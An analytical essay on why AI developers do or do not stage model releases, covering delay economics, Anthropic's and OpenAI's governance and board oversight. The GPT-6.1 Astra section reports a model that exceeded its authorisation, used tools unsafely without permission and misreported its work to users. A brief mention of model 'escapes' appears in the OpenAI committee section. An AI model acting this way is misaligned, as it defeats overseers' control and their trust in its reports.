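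Release dates are poor evidence of racing because faster development can also shorten the gaps between models. Qi expects these gaps to shrink as more developers reach the frontier, and they have shrunk, but developers have also become faster. METR, which spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Executives' statements are more direct evidence. Qi reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after a Google model overtook ChatGPT on important tests.

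### What a six-week delay might cost

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The following company and all its figures are invented. It has finished a model and is deciding whether to spend six weeks on a restricted release first. That pays for the company if

Δp·φ·H + I > d·m + q·V

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| d | length of the delay | 6 weeks |
| m | income the company loses per week of delay | $50 million |
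| q | probability that the delay costs the company its market lead | 0.1 |
| V | value of that lead to the company | $5 billion |
| Δp | amount by which staging lowers the probability of a major accident | 0.02 |
| H | total harm from such an accident | $100 billion |
| φ | share of that harm the company bears itself | 0.1 |
| I | all the company's other benefits from staging | unknown |

The delay costs the company 6 × $50 million in lost income and an expected 0.1 × $5 billion from losing its lead, for a total of $800 million. It prevents 0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion of expected harm, so society gains. But the company bears only a tenth of that harm, so the delay saves it only $200 million. The company will stage the release only if I exceeds $600 million.

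If staging had no other benefits, the company would have to bear 40% of the harm for it to pay off. Removing the threat from competitors wouldn't be enough to change this, because the lost income alone comes to $300 million. A cheaper option is to give everyone the model at once and withhold only the dangerous abilities, which account for 2% of the income at stake. The company would then lose $6 million over the six weeks and hardly risk its lead, since ordinary customers would have no reason to leave. If the safeguards on the general version work well enough to prevent the same harm, even a fairly selfish company should choose this option.

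For a company of Anthropic's size, $50 million a week is probably too low an estimate of what a delay would cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Most of that would continue during a delay, because customers can keep using the older models. But if the delay reduced sales by a tenth, six weeks would cost nearly $800 million, not counting any loss of market position.

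Lower costs would offset little of that lost revenue. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts the company's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, much of that for computing power. Anthropic must pay this whether or not it delays, so most of the lost revenue would be lost cash. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to wait.

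The value of a lead is harder to estimate. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on test scores at six to twelve months but predicts that the cost of switching suppliers will last. If so, V is small for a company whose customers have built their software around its models, and large for one trying to win those customers. The figures for Δp and H are guesses, and nobody has a good way to measure either. The inequality can show which differences between companies ought to matter, but it can't predict what a particular company will do.

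### What a company gains by staging

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that caution is good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. That is plausible, but a business can want a controllable model and still object to waiting for it. Wang and Soni found that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, told investors that the market would reward reliable AI but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The company didn't disclose how much it spends on safety.

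Liability changes φ more than it changes I, because it makes the developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Anthropic warned investors that it could face lawsuits over what its models do (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But no company can pay out more than it has, so φ shrinks as the accident gets bigger, and it shrinks soonest for small companies. Anthropic could in principle have paid for a $100 billion accident out of its reserves in June. Most developers couldn't, which gives them less reason to fear one. Rich companies should therefore stage their deployments more, and they do score better in the rankings, although the rankings mostly measure what companies write.

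Liability could also give developers some incentive to stage deployment. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says AI companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under such a rule, a record of careful staging would help a company in court.

Reputation is a similarly limited incentive, because a careful company is harmed by its competitors' accidents and they share the benefit of its caution. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry and bring on sweeping regulation. A company keeps more of the benefit when its caution helps it recruit. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates he has recruited joined because of some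 responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, though this doesn't show whether those companies then copy the practice. If a few hundred scarce researchers choose an employer partly for its caution, that could plausibly be worth $600 million, but nobody has published a figure.

A shortage of computing power makes restricting access cheaper. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic cannot sell what it lacks the capacity to run. If a company couldn't have served everyone anyway, keeping some people out loses it little, so m is small. But capacity can grow quickly. Anthropic expects that in December 2026 it will have all the computing power it is renting from SpaceXAI, the owner of the Grok models, at about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to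 humanity* (2026). If scarcity made its restrictions affordable, they should loosen in 2027.

A developer might also charge vetted customers more for capabilities that nobody else can get. A bank, for example, would presumably pay a lot for a model that finds vulnerabilities in its software before criminals do. There is little evidence yet that developers price access this way, and Mistral did the opposite in October, offering its preview of Large 4 at half price. Restricted tiers may be worth offering because they attract large customers who then buy other products, but that is a guess.

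### Revenue models and open weights

If delay costs matter, the developers that depend most on selling their newest model should be the least willing to wait. Anthropic is the clearest case of this dependence. It earns nearly all its revenue from AI, and most of that came from companies that use its models through an API or build them into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). OpenAI relied more on ChatGPT. Google and Meta depend less on selling models because they have advertising revenue, and Google also has its cloud business.

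Developers' actual behavior doesn't match that order. Anthropic, the dependent company, has accepted several delays on safety grounds, while Google released four Gemini models in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Qi's prediction that developers will release earlier when they sell to businesses through an API, because such customers are harder to win away later, fits the record no better. This evidence covers too few companies to refute the commercial explanation, but it suggests that the source of a company's revenue is a weak predictor on its own.

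Competition explains more about developers that trail the frontier. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi publish their models' weights. In early 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Yeni Safak cites a later estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. A company in second or third place can sell access to a closed model, but customers already attached to the leader have little reason to switch.

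In Qi's model, a company that trails the leader can do better by giving its AI model away than by keeping it closed. The follower earns nothing directly but makes the technology cheap and interchangeable, which erodes the leader's advantage. This is profitable if the follower's future profits in the changed market exceed the small profits it would have made as a closed competitor, so it needs something else to sell. Qi applies this to Meta, which had its social networks and advertising when it published its Llama models. The explanation also fits Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. It fits DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and sells little besides access to its models. Prestige, recruitment or its founder's convictions may matter more there.

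Open models seem to put pressure on prices. Yeni Safak reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of what customers spent there.

A developer that is behind the frontier and gives its model away loses few sales by waiting and has no lead to lose, so its reluctance to stage a release must have other causes. It gains from publishing only if many people adopt the model, and it can argue, often correctly, that a model behind the frontier adds little danger to what is already available. That argument weakens as the gap narrows. If open models are four months behind, an ability that a leading developer restricts in April could be available for anyone to download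 without restrictions in August. This also reduces the benefit of staging for the leader, because its vetting can protect people only until the followers catch up.

### What earlier delays cost Anthropic

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first Claude, but Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut", since he had wanted to avoid setting off a race and one started anyway. In this case Anthropic did lose its lead, the outcome whose probability is q in the inequality. The estimate depends on hindsight, though, because a 50-person company without ChatGPT's publicity might have released Claude to little notice.

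In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. He ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, even though the delay was short. This is one of the few known cases in which a developer held back a finished model until a test result came in.

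In 2026 Anthropic delayed its Mythos model. The newsletter Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would expect a company with a lead to use it for precautions. But all three accounts rely heavily on Anthropic's own statements, and the company benefits from a reputation for making sacrifices. Other developers may have given up as much through delays that went unreported.

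### November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay announcing a delay in training and a pause in releases. Press reports often treated the delay and the pause as the same thing.

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller-scale research continues and that the company is moving more than 100 people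 to security, alignment and monitoring. In a note to the essay, reported in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei conceded that the smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models it had already built, delaying some launches, until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It did not say how long the pause would last. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model during further testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both restrictions but applies the six-week figure to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the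 release pause.

Only the release pause and the limit on staff use count as staged deployment, because an untrained model has no users to restrict. The release pause has a stated condition for widening access, which many staged releases lack, but Anthropic didn't say how good the classifiers must become or which models are waiting. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause can't have covered every model.

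Both measures appear to contradict the racing argument, and thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But the training delay may be less of an exception than the release pause. Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the purpose was to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Theft of the weights would hurt Anthropic more directly than most accidents would, so φ is unusually high here and self-interest partly explains the delay. The release pause, about which Anthropic said less, is harder to explain commercially because better misuse classifiers mainly protect other people.

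The newsletter Tech Trenches infers that the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, which is consistent with the dates. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. If the inference is right, Anthropic presented the decision to investors as a risk and, a month later, to the public as leadership.

Investors didn't appear to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, WPXI reports. It would be convenient to conclude that the market rewards caution, but the rise proves little:

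- The compiler of a widely used set of share indexes, MSCI, was adding the stock at that day's close, as Tech Trenches points out, so funds that track the indexes had to buy it whatever Amodei wrote.
- The price was already recovering. According to Profile, it had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, and by the close before the essay it was back to about $92.
- The company was worth more than $1 trillion, so the day's gain came to well over $100 billion. A six-week delay can hardly be worth that much in either direction.

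Investors may also have liked the essay because large developers could afford to comply with its proposed regulations more easily than small ones could. One day's trading isn't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

The critics' best point is that outsiders can't verify the training delay. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, though the newsletter believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In Qi's model, too, voluntary commitments hold back a race only if competitors can observe whether a company keeps them. METR and other outside evaluators might be able to check the delay, because Anthropic has given them what it calls employee-like access, but thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting all the access the companies promised. The release pause is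 somewhat easier to check, since outsiders can see which models go on sale.

Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October. After Anthropic filed its prospectus at the end of that month, thezvi described Argon as still in its evaluation period. In November Google replaced it with Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. At that pace, a six-week restricted stage would last for most of the time before a model's successor arrived. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* said the model was available that day through the company's API, to businesses, and to paying subscribers.

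Neon was a weak test of Google's willingness to delay a release, because it ranks below Google's larger Carbon model and added little new danger. Google still planned to limit a version for cybersecurity work to defenders it trusts, through a scheme called the Fairwind Program, which resembles the tiers OpenAI had built for its own cyber models. Such a tier lets a company sell to nearly all its customers on the first day while withholding an ability that few of them need. If cost is what deters developers from staging, competition should lead them to abandon long delays for everyone well before they abandon restrictions like these. The behaviour of OpenAI and Google fits that inference, though two companies with similar programmes are a small sample.

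## Ownership, boards and internal sign-off

Two companies that would lose the same income by delaying a release can still decide differently, because different people make the final decision. To compare companies' governance structures, it is enough to know who can stop a release, whom those people answer to, and what they see beforehand. A director with a veto can't block a model she hasn't heard of. If a safety team sees every test result but answers to the chief executive, it can only advise him.

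Companies publish a good deal about the formal authority that a charter, contract or policy grants, but very little about whether anyone has used it. This makes it hard to test the usual claim that a company will stage its releases more if its structure protects a public mission from investors.

### OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions before they let the change go ahead. These are the main ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*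 (2025) with OpenAI:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
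- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

Delaware obtained the same power to halt releases, according to Delaware News (2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

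The committee predates these conditions. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left it in September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). By then the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of a new model, o1, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The attorneys general therefore mostly preserved an existing arrangement and made it harder to abolish.

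Below the committee is the Safety Advisory Group, a group of employees. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, makes this group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The 2025 version leaves the release decision to the company's leadership, which the committee oversees, so the people closest to the evidence can't stop a release themselves. Their role also has little legal backing. OpenAI wrote a second policy in 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that that policy does not give the advisory group the same responsibility. OpenAI presents the two policies as complementary.

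The best evidence that the committee has used its authority comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model. He said that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Less is publicly known about any other developer's board. But Kolter's testimony does not show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it had found anything wrong.

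The Not For Private Gain coalition doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no sign that they have dedicated staff. Until recently, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the Foundation's directors were overseeing a board they belonged to. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives avoiding "fragmented governance" as a reason for the overlap. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He is an observer on the company's board, so the committee now has two members without a vote there.

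OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the right of approval extends. It is also not public whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. If a committee can halt releases but doesn't hear about accidents inside the company, it has little control over internal deployment.

### Anthropic before and after its listing

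Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021 and added its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and with no financial interest in the company. A special class of stock lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and the number was to rise as the company aged and raised money. But under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

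Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Seven co-founders, through Founder LLC, control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Any four of these co-founders can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon and Alphabet have stakes worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the offer price, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that these are in non-voting stock.

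Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to force a release. The trust could try to stop one, but only through its choice of directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. Trustees who objected to a release would have to replace directors, and the new majority would then have to overrule Amodei or dismiss him. That might work against a lasting change of policy, but it seems far too slow for a single model. The trust is therefore at most an indirect check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI, though the company described it as a check when it made Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a trustee in July 2026.

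At Anthropic, management makes the decision directly. Under the 2024 version of the company's scaling policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" judged whether a model's safeguards were sufficient and informed the board and the trust. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither this committee nor the trust has publicly claimed to have delayed a model. OpenAI's overseers therefore have more formal power over a single release than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's trustees look more independent of the company.

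Anthropic's listing adds shareholders who may want faster returns. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) expects pressure for profits to test the company's commitment to put humanity's benefit first. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some legal protection if they resist that pressure. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the stock less for that reason.

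But a duty to balance interests gives directors wide discretion. They could release a risky model and argue that its public benefits outweighed the danger. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance, so people the model might harm can't. PBC status mainly protects directors who already want to be careful. OpenAI's rule that directors consider nothing but the mission is stricter, but it applies only to safety and security. Anthropic's latest delays came too soon after its listing to show how it will behave as a public company. OpenAI may list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

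### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no outside body with a veto over releases. At both companies the founders own shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, has about three fifths of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's, though neither is its chief executive. Other shareholders can propose safety measures but can't win a vote against the founders. For years Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

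Google DeepMind and Meta both have internal sign-off. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils review plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and under Meta's first framework, a few senior people made release decisions. The reviewers at both companies are employees, and they have no safety committee outside management to appeal to if management overrules them.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with him. xAI had itself been a benefit corporation, under Nevada law, until 2024. In March of that year it published the weights of its Grok-1 model, and within about two months it had dropped the legal status without announcing it. Grok-1 was behind the frontier, so publishing it may have added little danger. But the case shows how little PBC status requires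 when the controlling owner has no use for it.

Founder control makes releases depend on the founder's views, so a cautious founder could impose long delays without persuading anyone. Founder control can't explain why a company's behaviour changes while the same founders remain in control. Page and Brin held their majority both when Google withheld its Gopher and Imagen models and during the rapid Gemini 4 releases of autumn 2026. Anthropic is also founder-controlled, but seven people share the control and a trust chooses most of the board.

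### The GPT-4 test in India and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's earlier structure did not always ensure that models were approved before deployment. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. That year Microsoft began testing a version of Bing in India that used an early, unreleased form of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

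The test went ahead without the safety review that should have made it a careful first stage, though it might have looked like one from outside because it reached only a limited group of users. The joint board had formal authority over the release, but Microsoft had the model and could run it without asking the board. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, not from management.

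The directors had other trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, then a director, said in 2024 that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board's legal position was strong because its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped design this arrangement.

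Altman returned to OpenAI five days after the board fired him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, had pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Two of the directors who had fired Altman resigned as part of the settlement.

The crisis is evidence that this board could not dismiss a popular chief executive without explaining itself better. It is weaker evidence that a nonprofit board cannot restrain an AI company, though it is often cited as proof of that. The board wasn't trying to stop a release, and a six-week delay would have given the staff much less reason to leave. Kolter's committee, which works under the same nonprofit, says it met no resistance when it asked for delays, though those requests may have been small enough for management to accept.

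### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had begun releasing that month. It had planned to add the new model to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Major developers rarely shelve a finished model on safety grounds, so this should be a good case for finding out who has the authority to stop a release.

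The evidence came from internal tests. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model gave up less easily on difficult work than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations. OpenAI gave no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

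It is less clear who made the decision. OpenAI confirmed it as a company decision, and Jain explained it. The public accounts do not credit Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or Kolter's committee with making it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes it as "seemingly unilateral" and objects to a private company making such decisions at all. OpenAI's leadership most likely acted on its safety team's results, since the Preparedness Framework divides the work that way. Kolter's committee could have insisted on the decision, because its power to halt a release does not depend on a capability threshold, but there is no evidence that it had to.

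The case therefore only weakly supports the claim that nonprofit control made the difference. A company without a foundation might have done the same, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. But OpenAI evidently accepted some commercial cost, since the cancellation came a day before its annual developer conference and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

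OpenAI never released this version to the public, so the decision counts as withholding a model rather than staged deployment. OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The decision was separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. According to Mint, the incident behind that pause involved a different model.

### Pressure on boards, and review below them

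Sceptics about governance argue that boards give way once investors and staff want something badly enough. Their main evidence is the events of November 2023, but they can also point to OpenAI's restructuring. *The OpenAI governance transition*, a history of the change, reports that SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on OpenAI adopting a new structure. Investors helped to change the rules meant to protect the company from them, although the attorneys general limited what the investors got.

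Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers in 2023 that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. But investors can have influence without votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when it helped bring Altman back. Its leverage came from the money and computing power it supplied and its offer to hire the staff. Amazon and Alphabet, whose stakes in Anthropic carry no general vote, supply much of its computing power. Anthropic's employees own shares that they can increasingly sell. A trust that tried to remove Amodei over a delayed product would probably face opposition from investors and employees too.

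People who put more trust in internal sign-off reply that most of its effect comes earlier. Employees run the tests, find a problem and persuade management to wait, so the board never has to overrule anyone. In the known cases, the pressure to wait did mostly come from inside management:

| Decision | Who made it, as far as is known | Role of a board, committee or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first Claude in testing, 2022 | Amodei | The trust did not exist yet |
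| Anthropic runs more tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Amodei, after safety staff warned him | None known |
| OpenAI delays models on two occasions, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee requested the delays | Formal request |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, on its safety team's tests | Not disclosed |

Under this account, it is hard to interpret a committee's rare use of its veto. Managers who expect objections may fix or postpone a model before asking for approval, or the committee may never object to anything. Kolter's remark that questions alone caused delays is some evidence for the first explanation in OpenAI's case.

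Internal review can't explain much of the difference between developers, since METR found some form of accountability in every framework it compared. Developers may differ in whether a reviewer has anyone else to turn to after the chief executive says no. Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems* reports that when OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in 2023, the group was to send its recommendations to the leadership and the board at the same time. An executive who knows that directors have the same recommendations has more reason to act on them. That would be an effect of structure, but it is inferred from how the process works, and no public case demonstrates that it changed a decision.

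### Whether cautious founders choose the structures

Even if companies with protective structures do make more use of staged deployment, the cause may be their founders' views rather than the structure. Founders who worry about dangerous AI are more likely both to set up a trust or a nonprofit and to delay a model's release.

The order of events supports this objection. Amodei held back the first Claude in 2022, the year before Anthropic created its trust. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages five years before it had a safety committee, although it was a nonprofit at the time. The two companies with the most protective structures are also not independent cases, because Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter before he left to co-found Anthropic, according to TIME.

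A better test would be a structure imposed on an unwilling company. The October 2025 conditions on OpenAI come closest. OpenAI has restricted and withheld more models since then, but the conditions may not be the reason, because its committee could already stop releases and its models became much more dangerous in the same months. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article by Fan and Nguyen, discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. If a legislature did that, developers with indifferent founders would have the same kind of committee as developers with worried ones, so the committee's effect would be easier to see.

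A change of leadership would provide another test, because a governance structure can outlast the people who chose it. KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's co-founders have left and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly. If Anthropic still delays models under a chief executive who never shared Amodei's worries, that will be stronger evidence than exists now that the trust contributes to those delays.

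## Leaders' beliefs and pressure from employees

If cautious founders set up protective structures and also delay releasing their models, their beliefs may matter more than the structures. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, argued that the backgrounds of a company's top managers partly predict its strategy and results. Hambrick restated the premise in *Upper echelons theory* (2007), writing that executives' experiences, values and personalities shape how they interpret a situation and therefore what they choose. Two chief executives could respond differently to the same worrying test result if one takes it as a reason to wait and the other doubts the test.

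Other scholars think leaders have little room to act on their beliefs, since organisations resist change and copy each other. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) describes a compromise in which leaders matter in proportion to their freedom to act. Applied to AI developers, the theory predicts that companies whose leaders worry most about dangerous models will stage more of their releases, and that a company's practice will change when it changes leaders. Both effects should be largest where a founder controls the votes.

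### How much a chief executive explains

Researchers have tried to measure the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company results associated with who is in charge. They usually take many companies' return on assets (yearly profit relative to what a company owns) over many years. They calculate how much of the variation the calendar year accounts for, then how much more the industry, the company, and lastly the chief executive each add. The last addition is the CEO effect. In a typical study from 2007, the company accounted for 19.1% of the variation and the chief executive for 13.4%.

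*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) argues that this method attributes the results of luck to chief executives. Fitza got a CEO effect of 17.7% from real data, then replaced every company's return with a random number and ran the analysis again. The effect should have vanished, but it averaged 13.3% over 100 trials, which left only about four percentage points that he could clearly distinguish from chance.

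The false effect arises because most chief executives serve for only a few years. The average of a few random numbers rarely equals the company's long-run average, and the method attributes the difference to the person. On purely random data, the size of the false effect is roughly

(number of chief executives − number of companies) / number of yearly results

Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated the exercise in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, using 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results. The formula gives 10.9% for that sample, and they measured 11.0%.

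Quigley and Graffin replied that an existing statistic, adjusted R-squared, corrects for this problem by penalising a model for each extra category it fits. Using it reduced the CEO effect to zero in the random data and 13.0% in the real data. They also used multilevel modelling, which accounts for chief executives belonging to companies and companies to industries. With this method, the CEO effect was about 22% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

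Fitza still disagreed in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), arguing that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. This is plausible because luck in business often lasts. Random numbers drawn separately for each year mostly cancel out over a long tenure, but a product that happens to sell well for five years makes whoever is in charge look good throughout.

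Releasing a model is a decision, so luck should affect it less than it affects profit. Wernicke and colleagues made the same argument about corporate social responsibility, the voluntary things a company does for people other than its owners, and found that chief executives explain about 30% of the variation in it. Their method compares each leader with the previous one, while older methods compare each leader with the company's average. If three successive leaders score 5, 10 and 12, the second gets 1 point under the older methods, because the average is 9, and 5 points under theirs.

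The 30% is hard to compare with Quigley and Graffin's figures because this method tends to produce larger effects. An earlier study that applied it to return on assets got 38.5%, so these results don't suggest that leaders influence deliberate policies more than they influence profits. But the 30% estimate held up when Wernicke and colleagues looked only at changes of leader that had outside causes, which is some evidence that the leaders themselves made a difference. It seems reasonable to expect that leaders also affect release policy, but not to use these figures to estimate how much.

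### What leaders said and what their companies did

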